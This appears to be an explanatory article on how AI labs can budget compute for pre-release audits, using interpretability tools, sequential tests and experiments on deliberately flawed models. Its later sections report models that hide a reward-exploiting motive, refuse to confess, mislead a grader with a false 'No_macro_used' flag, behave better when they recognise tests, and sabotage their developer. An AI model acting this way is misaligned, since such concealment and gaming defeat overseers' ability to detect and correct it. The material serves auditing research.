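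When tasks have different deadlines, Dean and Boddy plan backwards from the last one. Suppose a lab must finish auditing one model in 10 days and another in 20, using the same chips, and the two audits have the same profile. The last 10 days can only go to the second model. The lab should then allocate the first 10 by comparing the first model's first day of auditing with the second model's eleventh, so the first model gets all 10 days. Splitting the chips evenly while both audits were open would give the first model 5 days' worth of compute and the second 15.

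### Contract algorithms and the factor of four

Some procedures, called contract algorithms, give better answers with more compute but require the amount to be set in advance. Training an SAE is often like this, because the lab chooses the dictionary size and training length beforehand and may lower the learning rate towards zero over the planned run. Stopping such a run halfway can give a worse SAE than completing a run planned to be half as long.

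A lab that does not know its deadline can still use a contract algorithm by running it repeatedly, with planned lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and keeping the result of the longest finished run. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) gives the guarantee that a lab interrupted at any time $t$ has a finished run of length at least $t/4$. For example, at time 14 the runs of 1, 2 and 4 are complete, but the run of 8 would end at time 15. The lab has a result from a run of length 4, but with a known deadline it could have finished a run of length 14.

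The proof is short. By the time the run of length $2^n$ finishes, the lab has used $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^n = 2^{n+1} - 1$ units. The next run finishes at $2^{n+2} - 1$. Until then, the longest finished run has length $2^n$, so the elapsed time divided by that length stays below

$$\frac{2^{n+2} - 1}{2^n} < 4$$

No other schedule can guarantee a smaller ratio. To see why, suppose one kept the ratio within some $r < 4$. Let $s_i$ be the total time used when run $i$ finishes, so that the run's length is $s_i - s_{i-1}$. Just before the next run finishes, the elapsed time is almost $s_{i+1}$, so the schedule needs $s_{i+1} \le r(s_i - s_{i-1})$. Dividing by $s_i$, and writing $g_i = s_{i+1}/s_i$ for the growth in total time, gives

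$$g_i \le r\left(1 - \frac{1}{g_{i-1}}\right) \le \frac{r}{4}\, g_{i-1}$$

The second step uses $1 - 1/g \le g/4$, which rearranges to $(g-2)^2 \ge 0$. If $r < 4$, the growth factor shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with every run and eventually falls below 1. But the total time cannot shrink, so no schedule can have $r < 4$. Equality holds only at $g = 2$, which is doubling. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that, under very mild assumptions, doubling schedules are the only optimal ones.

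Cutting compute to a quarter is tolerable because explanations improve slowly as compute grows. On the invented curve with exponent −0.3, that cut makes the part of the error above the floor about 1.5 times as large.

A lab that knows roughly when it will release a model can also choose run lengths so that a run finishes just before then. If the release is eight weeks away, runs of half a week, one week, two weeks and four weeks take seven and a half weeks in total. The lab then has a four-week result by the expected date, or a two-week result if the release moves forward by a week.

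### Which parts of an audit can stop early?

An audit combines both kinds of procedure:

| Stage | What the lab has if it stops halfway |
|---|---|
| Collecting activations | Data for a smaller training run |
| Training an SAE | Often a poor SAE, unless it planned for a shorter run |
| Training an NLA | A usable NLA from the last saved copy |
| Labelling features | Labels for half of them |
| Investigation by an AI agent | All finished investigations, but perhaps nothing from the current one |
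| Testing by steering | Nothing conclusive until the comparison runs are complete |

A lab can make some of these stages easier to interrupt. For example, the agents of Sheshadri and colleagues gave their guesses only at the end of an investigation. Asking an agent for its current guesses every few thousand tokens would turn one investigation into an anytime algorithm and would add little text. Labelling can already be interrupted, but its profile depends on the order in which the lab labels features. If the order is random, half the work covers half of what matters. If the lab starts with the features that are active on suspicious transcripts, early labels should be worth more than later ones, as the steepest-slope rule requires.

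Training an SAE is the hardest stage to fit into the scheme, because the SAE doesn't help the audit until someone reads its features. A lab interrupted just after training has used its compute and found nothing. It is therefore safer to train a small SAE and use it in an investigation before starting a larger one, even if the lab later discards the small one.

### Explanations that improve in stages

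Ideally, an auditor could read a short explanation first and add detail later without wasting any of the first reading. William Equitz and Thomas Cover worked out when this is possible in *Successive Refinement of Information*, published in 1991. Let $\hat{X}_1$ be a rough copy of the original $X$, and $\hat{X}_2$ a more accurate one with error $D_2$. A sender who describes both conveys this much information about the original:

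$$I(X; \hat{X}_1, \hat{X}_2) = I(X; \hat{X}_2) + I(X; \hat{X}_1 \mid \hat{X}_2)$$

The first term on the right is at least $R(D_2)$, the fewest bits needed for the accurate copy alone. The two-stage description therefore wastes no bits only if the second term is zero, meaning the rough copy contains no information about the original that the accurate copy lacks. Equitz and Cover proved that this condition is also sufficient if each copy is optimal for its own error.

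Gaussian data meet the condition. For the earlier activation with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, lowering the permitted error per component from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the best allocation from 1.5, 0.5 and 0 bits to 2, 1 and 0. No component loses bits as the budget grows, so everything the sender has already transmitted stays useful.

SAE dictionaries can fail to meet it. In the earlier example of two concepts that usually occur together, the best single feature was a mixture of both, while the best pair had one feature for each concept. If a lab keeps the mixed feature and adds one for concept A, the two features still cannot rebuild a token where only concept B is present, because SAE strengths cannot be negative. The lab would have to add a third feature or discard the first. An auditor who had already studied the mixed feature would have to start again.

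*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues in 2025, presents an SAE that learns to describe activations in stages. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. The researcher chooses several dictionary sizes, say 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000, and training adds up the reconstruction errors for all of them:

$$\sum_{m \in \{1000,\, 4000,\, 16000\}} \Big\lVert x - c - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

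The first 1,000 features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, so they tend to represent general concepts, and later features add detail. This reduces feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might stay off for "short" because "short" has its own feature. An auditor who relied on the general feature would miss those cases without knowing it.

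Bussmann and colleagues found much less absorption in nested SAEs than in ordinary ones. The nested SAEs also did better on tests of how well features isolate concepts, but had slightly higher reconstruction error. The absorption results are more persuasive, because Chanin later found serious faults in two of the standard isolation tests. Nesting helps with labelling and reading, where an auditor can start with the first 1,000 features and stop when time runs out. It saves no training compute, since the lab trains the whole dictionary at once.

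Another approach, an old signal-processing method called matching pursuit, makes the encoder interruptible. It finds the feature most closely aligned with the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. When an activation is the sum of the first two of the three directions 120 degrees apart, the ordinary one-pass encoder leaves 25 per cent of the squared length unexplained. Matching pursuit leaves 75 per cent after one step, 19 per cent after two and 5 per cent after three, and the error keeps shrinking with every further step.

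Costa, Fel and colleagues built this method into an SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025). This SAE's error keeps falling as the user allows more steps, even beyond the number used in training. By contrast, Gao and colleagues found that an ordinary SAE trained with a fixed number of active features can get worse when it uses more than that number, although training with two different numbers largely solved the problem.

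Matching pursuit has two drawbacks for an audit. First, each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so a description with 64 features takes about 64 times the compute of a single pass, unless the software reuses earlier comparisons. Second, a more flexible encoder may fit noise. In tests on artificial data, published in 2026, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching-pursuit SAEs lowered their reconstruction error without learning the true features. An auditor can stop such an SAE at any point and keep its most accurate reconstruction so far, but the features it used may not give the best explanation.

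### How much is the next unit worth?

To decide when to stop an audit, a lab must compare the value of a better answer with the compute and time needed to get it. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz 2013, dating from 1987) describes a program that monitors a patient with breathing trouble in intensive care. The program estimates the probability of a condition to decide on a costly treatment. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but any answer is worth less the longer the patient waits. The net value therefore rises to a peak and then falls, and the program should stop at the peak even though more computing would still improve the estimate.

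If the patient deteriorates, the peak comes earlier and the best method may change. Horvitz compares a method that improves steadily with one that gives a rough answer quickly and then improves little. The steady method is better only when there is enough time.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's general definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computing involved. An audit step therefore has value only if its result could change what the lab does. If a lab would release the model whatever a test showed, the test has no value for that decision.

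For an audit, let $p$ be the probability that the model has a serious defect and $L$ the loss from releasing it with the defect, in the same units as compute. Suppose the lab has several methods, and method $i$ catches the defect with probability $D_i(c_i)$ after $c_i$ units of compute. If the methods catch separate kinds of defect, these probabilities add up. If the lab can also repair any defect it finds at no cost, its expected total cost is

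$$p L \left(1 - \sum_i D_i(c_i)\right) + \sum_i c_i$$

Spending one more unit on method $i$ reduces the expected loss by about $pL\,D_i'(c_i)$, where $D_i'$ is the slope of the method's curve. With diminishing returns, the lab should continue until

$$p L\, D_i'(c_i) = 1$$

for every method it uses. A lab whose budget runs out first should make the slopes equal, because otherwise it could catch more defects by moving a unit from the flatter curve to the steeper one.

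Suppose, for example, that the probability of a defect is 0.1, the loss is 10,000 units, and the lab has two methods:

$$D_{\text{slow}}(c) = 0.6\left(1 - e^{-c/100}\right), \qquad D_{\text{quick}}(c) = 0.3\left(1 - e^{-c/20}\right)$$

Neither can catch the remaining 10 per cent of possible defects. The first unit of compute reduces the expected loss by 15 units if spent on the quick method and by 6 if spent on the slow one. The lab should therefore spend its first 18 units on the quick method, after which both methods offer the same gain per unit. From then on, the quick method's returns decline five times as fast, so the lab should spend five units on the slow method for every one on the quick method. The gain from another unit falls to 1 when the lab has spent $100 \ln 6$, or 179 units, on the slow method and $20 \ln 15$, or 54 units, on the quick one.

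| Plan | Slow | Quick | Chance of catching a defect, if there is one | Expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100 units, all on the slow method | 100 | 0 | 0.38 | 721 |
| 100 units, split evenly | 50 | 50 | 0.51 | 589 |
| 100 units, best split | 68 | 32 | 0.535 | 565 |
| No limit | 179 | 54 | 0.78 | 453 |

In this example, the limit on total compute matters more than the exact split. An even split does almost as well as the best one, though leaving out the quick method altogether is a serious mistake. At 100 units, one more unit of compute would still reduce the expected loss by 3, so a lab that stops there gives up a benefit worth three times that unit.

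If a method needs set-up, such as training an SAE, the lab should also compare the compute needed for set-up with the method's net gain. At its best level of compute, 179 units, the slow method avoids 500 units of expected loss, a net gain of 321. The lab should set it up only if doing so takes less than 321 units, or if the tool will serve several audits. A tight budget lowers that limit. With 100 units in total, a set-up of 40 is worthwhile because the remaining 60 units, properly divided, catch a defect with probability 0.39, against 0.30 for the quick method alone. With a set-up of 70, the probability falls to 0.25, and the lab would do better to use only the quick method.

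*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the best policy never uses more compute on average than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a unit of compute. Here a perfect audit would save 1,000 units, so the best policy uses at most 1,000 units on average. It may use more in a particular case if the evidence stays balanced for a long time.

The calculation becomes harder when two methods can catch the same defect, because running one lowers the value of running the other. The lab then has to reassess all its options after each step. It also cannot rank audits by scoring each one separately. Hay and colleagues show this with a choice between three options, which could be models a lab might deploy. Model A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, model B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and the lab already knows the third model's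 value. Each audit of A or B reveals that model's exact value but subtracts 0.2 from the lab's payoff.

| Value of the known model | Best plan that audits A first | Best plan that audits B first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

The better first step changes between the rows even though A and B stay the same, so where the next unit of compute should go depends partly on what the lab would do if the audit went badly.

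### Looking more than one step ahead

The slope rule compares the gain from the next unit of compute with its cost. *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 2001) proves that this rule is optimal if the expected gain never increases as quality improves, the cost of time never falls, and checking progress takes negligible time. Audits often break the first condition. For example, training an SAE catches no defects by itself, so a lab that looked only one step ahead would never train one.

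Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule never continues when the best policy would stop. But the rule may stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several results. For instance, if a lab delays a release only when two separate tests confirm a problem, no single test can change its decision, so the one-step rule would run none.

Hansen and Zilberstein solve this by working backwards from the last possible moment. Let $U(q,t)$ be the value of stopping at time $t$ with an answer of quality $q$. The best achievable value is then

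$$V(q,t) = \max\left\{ U(q,t),\; \sum_{q'} \Pr(q' \mid q)\, V(q', t+1) \right\}$$

The first option is to stop. The second is to continue for one more step, which leads to each quality $q'$ with some probability, and then to choose optimally again.

Suppose an auditor finds a suspicious feature. A first test uses 10 units of compute and shows, half the time, that the lead is a false alarm. A second test also uses 10 units and, if the lead survived the first, confirms a defect with probability 0.6. Finding the defect is worth 100 units. An auditor following the one-step rule counts only the 10 units spent on the first test and stops, for a value of 0. Committing to both tests in advance is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 100 − 20, or 10 units. Running the first test, and the second only if the lead survives, is worth 0.5 × (60 − 10) − 10, or 15 units.

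Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, measured the benefit of looking ahead on a standard problem, finding a short route through many cities. For 90 cities, a stopping rule that looked one step ahead lost 37 per cent of the attainable value on average, because the route often stopped improving for a while and then improved again. A rule that looked further ahead lost 1.4 per cent. Audits probably stall in the same way, since an investigation may turn up nothing for hours before it finds a lead.

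### Stopping when the results look good

Besides using compute efficiently, a lab has to report what its audit found. How it decides when to stop the audit can make its conclusion look better supported than it is.

Suppose a lab wants to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than 10 per cent of runs of some test. It wants a method that would wrongly pass a model with a true rate of 10 per cent at most 5 per cent of the time. Any one of these results would be enough, if the lab chose the number of runs in advance:

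- 29 runs with no misbehaviour
- 46 runs with at most one case
- 61 runs with at most two cases

Now suppose the lab starts with 29 runs and sees one case. Instead of reporting a failure, it continues to 46 runs, then to 61 if necessary, stopping as soon as it meets one of the three standards. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent passes at the first check with probability 0.047, at the second with probability 0.025 and at the third with probability 0.018. Its total probability of passing is 9 per cent, nearly twice what the lab would report, although each check is valid on its own. This probability rises further with more checks.

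Anytime-valid tests remain valid however often someone looks at the results and whenever they stop. They developed from the sequential tests that Abraham Wald published in 1945. In a simple version, the lab keeps a score that starts at 1 and chooses a misbehaviour rate that it hopes is closer to the truth than 10 per cent, say 2 per cent. After each run, it multiplies the score by the probability of the result at 2 per cent divided by its probability at 10 per cent. A run without misbehaviour multiplies the score by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, and a run with misbehaviour multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2.

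If the true rate is 10 per cent, the average multiplier is

$$0.9 \times \frac{0.98}{0.90} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.02}{0.10} = 1$$

so the expected score stays at 1 however the lab decides when to stop. If the true rate is higher, the expected score falls. Now imagine that the lab stops as soon as the score reaches 20. The expected score at that point is still at most 1, so the probability of ever reaching 20 can be at most 1/20. The lab can therefore check after every run, stop at 20, and wrongly pass such a model at most 5 per cent of the time.

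The test needs moderately more runs in this example. The model needs 36 clean runs to pass instead of 29, and each case of misbehaviour adds about 19 more. If the true misbehaviour rate is 2 per cent, the test takes about 60 runs on average. A lab that runs out of compute early still has a valid result. If the highest score so far is 8, it can report an error probability of 1/8 instead of 1/20. The lab can therefore use the slope rule to decide when to stop, then report the error probability that its highest score supports.

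A claim that an audit procedure wrongly passes at most 5 per cent of unsafe models depends on the stopping rule, because the rule is part of the procedure. A Bayesian who starts with a sound prior probability and sees all the runs can ignore the rule when judging the model, since 29 clean runs are the same evidence whether or not the lab would have continued after a failure. But outside readers usually see only a summary, and they may distrust the lab's prior.

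The guarantee of an anytime-valid test fails if the lab switches to easier prompts after a failure, or restarts the score and reports only the best attempt. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts passes it is about 40 per cent. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the behaviour that the lab chose to measure.

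### Where would the curves come from?

The allocation rule needs a performance profile for each audit method, and researchers have little of the data required to build one. Svegliato and colleagues note that building a profile for an ordinary algorithm often means solving more than a thousand example problems to completion. To profile an audit method, an auditor would need models whose defects are already known. A lab could start with the 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues built, run each method on them at several budgets, and record how often it finds the planted behaviour.

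The resulting curves would be imprecise. If a method succeeds on half of 56 models, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 percentage points in either direction. The models share only 14 kinds of behaviour, so the real margin is probably wider, and it would be about 26 points if success depended entirely on the kind of behaviour. The slope of a curve is even harder to estimate than its height, because it depends on the difference between two such measurements.

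A profile may also fail to transfer to a new model. Svegliato and colleagues give three reasons that apply directly to audits. The profile averages over many problems, and the one at hand may be different. It relies on a guess about what kinds of problem will come up, and the guess may be wrong. Any change to the algorithm, the problem or the system also requires a new profile. In an audit, the problem changes with every new model. Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than defects that arise naturally in training, and nobody knows by how much.

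If both methods in the example were only half as effective as the lab's profile indicated, the best split of 100 units would still be 68 and 32, because halving both slopes leaves them equal. But the best total budget would fall from 233 units to 150. Tests on planted behaviours are therefore a better guide to dividing a fixed budget than to setting one. This holds only if the profile's error affects all methods equally. If a white-box method transfers less well to new models than a black-box one, the split will be wrong too.

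Svegliato and colleagues predict progress from the run itself instead of from a profile prepared beforehand. They fit a curve to the quality of the answers so far, extend it, and stop when the projected gain no longer justifies more computation. On the 90-city problem, the rule that used this forecast lost 1.4 per cent of the attainable value, against 3.7 per cent for a comparable rule that used a prepared profile.

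A lab could do the same for SAE training, because it can measure the reconstruction error at any time. Doing so for the whole audit is much harder. Hansen and Zilberstein point out that a monitor often cannot determine how good the current answer is, because that depends on the best possible answer, which is unknown. Similarly, an auditor who has found six defects does not know how many remain.

Two teams that audit a model separately could give a rough estimate of how many defects it has, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If one team finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, then the second team found half of the first team's defects. If it also found half of all defects, there are about 20, of which the teams have found 16. This estimate is usually too low, because a defect that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the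 other. Teams that use different tools should miss fewer of the same defects, so a lab would learn more by giving one team white-box tools and the other only black-box tools than by running the same audit twice.

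## What has white-box compute found in real audits?

Nobody knows how many defects an ordinary model has, so researchers test audit methods by training a flaw into a model and asking other people, or AI agents, to find it. These experiments give success rates, but only for flaws researchers thought to plant. Pre-release audits deal with real problems, but they mostly produce case studies.

### A model with a hidden motive

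Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues built a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited errors in such scores. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused this model, its training began with invented documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, but others could do harm, such as a preference against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

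Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find the motive without telling them what it was. Three teams found it, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. Because the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, which contained the invented documents, the experiment doesn't show how much the activations contributed.

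Anthropic then gave the same kind of task to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three of them. One investigates a single model in depth. It found the root cause in 10 to 13 per cent of runs, according to a secondary source, TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. Combining the findings of several investigations raised this to 42 per cent. Four or five runs would reach the same rate if runs were independent and one correct report were enough. Another agent holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, and it uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. The third writes new behavioural tests, and 88 per cent of them measured what they were supposed to.

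Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the 2025 investigating agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. Auditors may not have an SAE of the first kind in a real audit. Such an SAE may also work mainly as an elaborate way of searching the training data, in which case a lab that has the data could search it directly and save the compute.

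### Fifty-six models and a fixed number of tokens

Results from a model with one planted motive are a narrow basis for choosing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and taught it each of 14 behaviours in two ways: from example conversations, and from invented documents that described the model as behaving that way. They then trained two copies of each version not to confess. One copy learned to imitate answers that gave nothing away. The other was also penalised for confessing, which made it harder to audit. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

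The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
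| Generating the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All of these except the last are black-box tools. White-box tools helped on some of the easier targets. Among models that were trained on documents, and whose training not to confess used only imitation, the average success rate rose from 40.2 per cent to 46.9 per cent with the five white-box tools. The rate hardly changed for models trained on example conversations. The best white-box tools were a steering method and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. Each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs gave little benefit on any group of models.

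How the flaw was trained into the model affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 87 and 83 per cent of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents. If the overall rate of 58 per cent is a plain average of the four groups, the rate on models trained on conversations was about 31 per cent. A lab that tested its tools only on document-trained models could badly overestimate how often those tools would find flaws in other models.

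Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator agent. Sometimes the agent rarely used the tool, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or had the evidence but did not form the right hypothesis from it. A lab might therefore gain more from a better investigator than from a more accurate SAE. However, these results come from a small investigator model, and a stronger one might make better use of white-box evidence.

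The comparison also does not hold compute equal. The limit of 25,000 tokens per investigation does not count the tools' output, the target's many answers to the helper model's prompts, the 106 scenarios that Petri ran on each target, or the five questions that the activation oracle answered at each token position. It also excludes the compute used to train the SAE. The results therefore show which tools helped an agent with a fixed amount of its own reasoning, but not which tool finds the most for a given amount of compute.

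The success rates are probably higher than a real audit would achieve with the same tools, because the grader knew the right answer. An auditor with ten guesses would have to work out which one, if any, was correct.

### Success without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later tested NLAs, the tools that describe activations in prose, on the model with the hidden motive. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different sets of tools. They chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had not learned about the original experiment, whose results would have given away the answer.

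Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the flawed model's training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to suggest chocolate in a recipe, read NLA descriptions across the answer, and found the behaviour described as a known bias of reward models. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They had features for individual quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

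This is the strongest experimental evidence that white-box compute can reveal something an auditor would otherwise miss, but it has several weaknesses. An NLA starts as two copies of its target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional paper, and it did not discover the motive from activations alone. That advantage is fair, because a lab auditing its own model would train an NLA the same way. The researchers also changed the grading rules to count evidence from a model's internals, and tuned the rules on 22 reports that two of the researchers had graded by hand. The change seems reasonable, though it could favour the tool they had built.

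The NLA's advantage disappeared when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the answer almost immediately. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they expected the cause to be there and spent most of their effort on it. The NLA did help in that case. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks that agents found in any condition.

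SAEs did little to help the investigating agents in either experiment. The results differ more for white-box tools in general, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test NLAs, and they applied their activation oracle to a fixed set of 50 general prompts. The agents with an NLA could choose what to read after seeing how the model behaved. That freedom and the stronger investigator, rather than the NLA, may explain some of the difference.

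### What the audits of Claude turned up

Several white-box findings come from Anthropic's own pre-release audits. In most of the published cases, someone had already noticed odd behaviour in the model's outputs, and auditors used white-box methods to find the cause.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the switch and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

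Because these references were so persistent, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them. The training data is good corroboration because it is independent of the NLA. The finding is also useful to a lab, which can correct faulty data but can do little if it knows only that a model sometimes responds in Russian.

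In another case, automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results. In one test, the user asked for a sum whose answer was 491, and the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own figure. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

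To check this, the researchers used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it influenced the final answer more than a feature for the tool's result, 492. The graphs support the claim that the model calculated the answer in advance. They are weaker evidence about whether it meant to deceive, since a model could use its own figure and still intend to hide the conflict. SAEs had not helped the automated investigators, but they helped here because the researchers already had a specific hypothesis to test.

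In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, white-box evidence suggested a motive for a false statement in the model's code. The model had instructions to complete a task without macros, which are short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The contradiction was visible in the code. According to the NLA descriptions, the model was thinking about whoever would grade its work and regarded the variable as a way to mislead them, though its written reasoning never mentioned a grader.

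In a follow-up experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. As with the rabbit couplet, the researchers then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more frequent, and steering in a random direction had less effect.

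This shows that an NLA can detect a belief about rewards that influences a model's behavior, but it does not confirm the reading of Mythos Preview, which is a different model on a different task. The experiment is also fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the effect does not seem to reproduce on the public version of the model.

### Detecting unspoken suspicion

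A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Auditors can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but this misses any suspicion it doesn't mention. To look for unspoken suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their NLA descriptions of 50 random tokens and counted a response as test-aware if any description referred to a test. A language model judged whether each description did so, and it agreed with human graders on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions.

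The measure exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced suspicion. By comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect its suspicion. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the measure in the expected direction on all six tests. Rewriting prompts to look more like real requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Together with the low rate on ordinary work, these results are reasonable evidence that the measure tracks something real. The measure can be used to compare tests, but a score of 20 per cent does not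 mean that the model suspected a test 20 per cent of the time.

Reading the descriptions takes little compute compared with training the tools. At the earlier figure of $10^{14}$ operations per description, 50 descriptions for each of 1,000 responses take $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for training one large SAE. A lab could probably also learn something by asking the model whether the transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect NLAs to be more reliable than asking if a model is willing to lie, but their tests did not compare the two.

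### Does the whole audit work?

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's whole audit procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained models to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

Five models are too few to establish a detection rate. A procedure that catches only 37 per cent of such saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5 per cent of the time. The saboteurs were also designed to be easy to catch. The result gives some reassurance about open sabotage, but white-box access should matter most for saboteurs that conceal their aims.

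### Where simpler methods did better

A simple white-box method can change the result of an audit. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognising the tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering direction for test awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent.

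The lab obtained the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it. Finding the direction took negligible compute, although the lab also had to rerun the tests. Steering can disturb a model in other ways, so it is hard to prove that the additional misbehaviour came from removing the model's awareness of being tested. But a test without steering would have given a falsely reassuring result, which makes this one of the most valuable white-box findings for the compute it took.

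In 2025, Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly found that classifiers built from SAE features were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe learns one direction from labelled examples and measures how far an activation points along it. The team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they report that this was mostly false.

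A probe takes far less compute to train than an SAE. Suppose a lab collects 10,000 labelled requests of 100 tokens each and runs the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model on them. This takes about $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and training the probe adds almost nothing. The earlier estimate for one large SAE was $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations, over 300,000 times as much. Checking a token with the finished probe takes no more compute than checking one SAE feature.

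A probe can only detect what its examples represent, so a lab has to know what it is looking for. Nanda and colleagues therefore still see SAEs as useful for discovering things nobody expected, such as a hidden goal. When the target is clear, they recommend building a dataset for it instead. This suggests spending an audit budget first on probes for known dangers and reserving SAEs and NLAs for open-ended searches and unexplained behaviour.

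### Two laboratories change direction

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and mostly judged them by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. Nanda and colleagues now consider that way of judging them a mistake, because nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose. They call their new approach pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a task that stands in for a real safety problem, such as finding a hidden goal that a model was trained to have, and try the simplest methods first. A more complex method has to do better than those on the same task.

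They also doubt that anyone will fully reverse-engineer a large model soon. SAEs leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing. Models can compensate when researchers switch off a component, which makes experiments hard to interpret. The behaviour that matters most now involves long reasoning and many tool calls, but most interpretability methods work best on a short piece of text.

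Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team previously aimed mainly to explain a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

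Lindsey's reasons weaken the case for full decomposition but support spending on white-box compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, audits that rely on what models write will miss more. Lindsey also mentions that after real incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computers, investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking".

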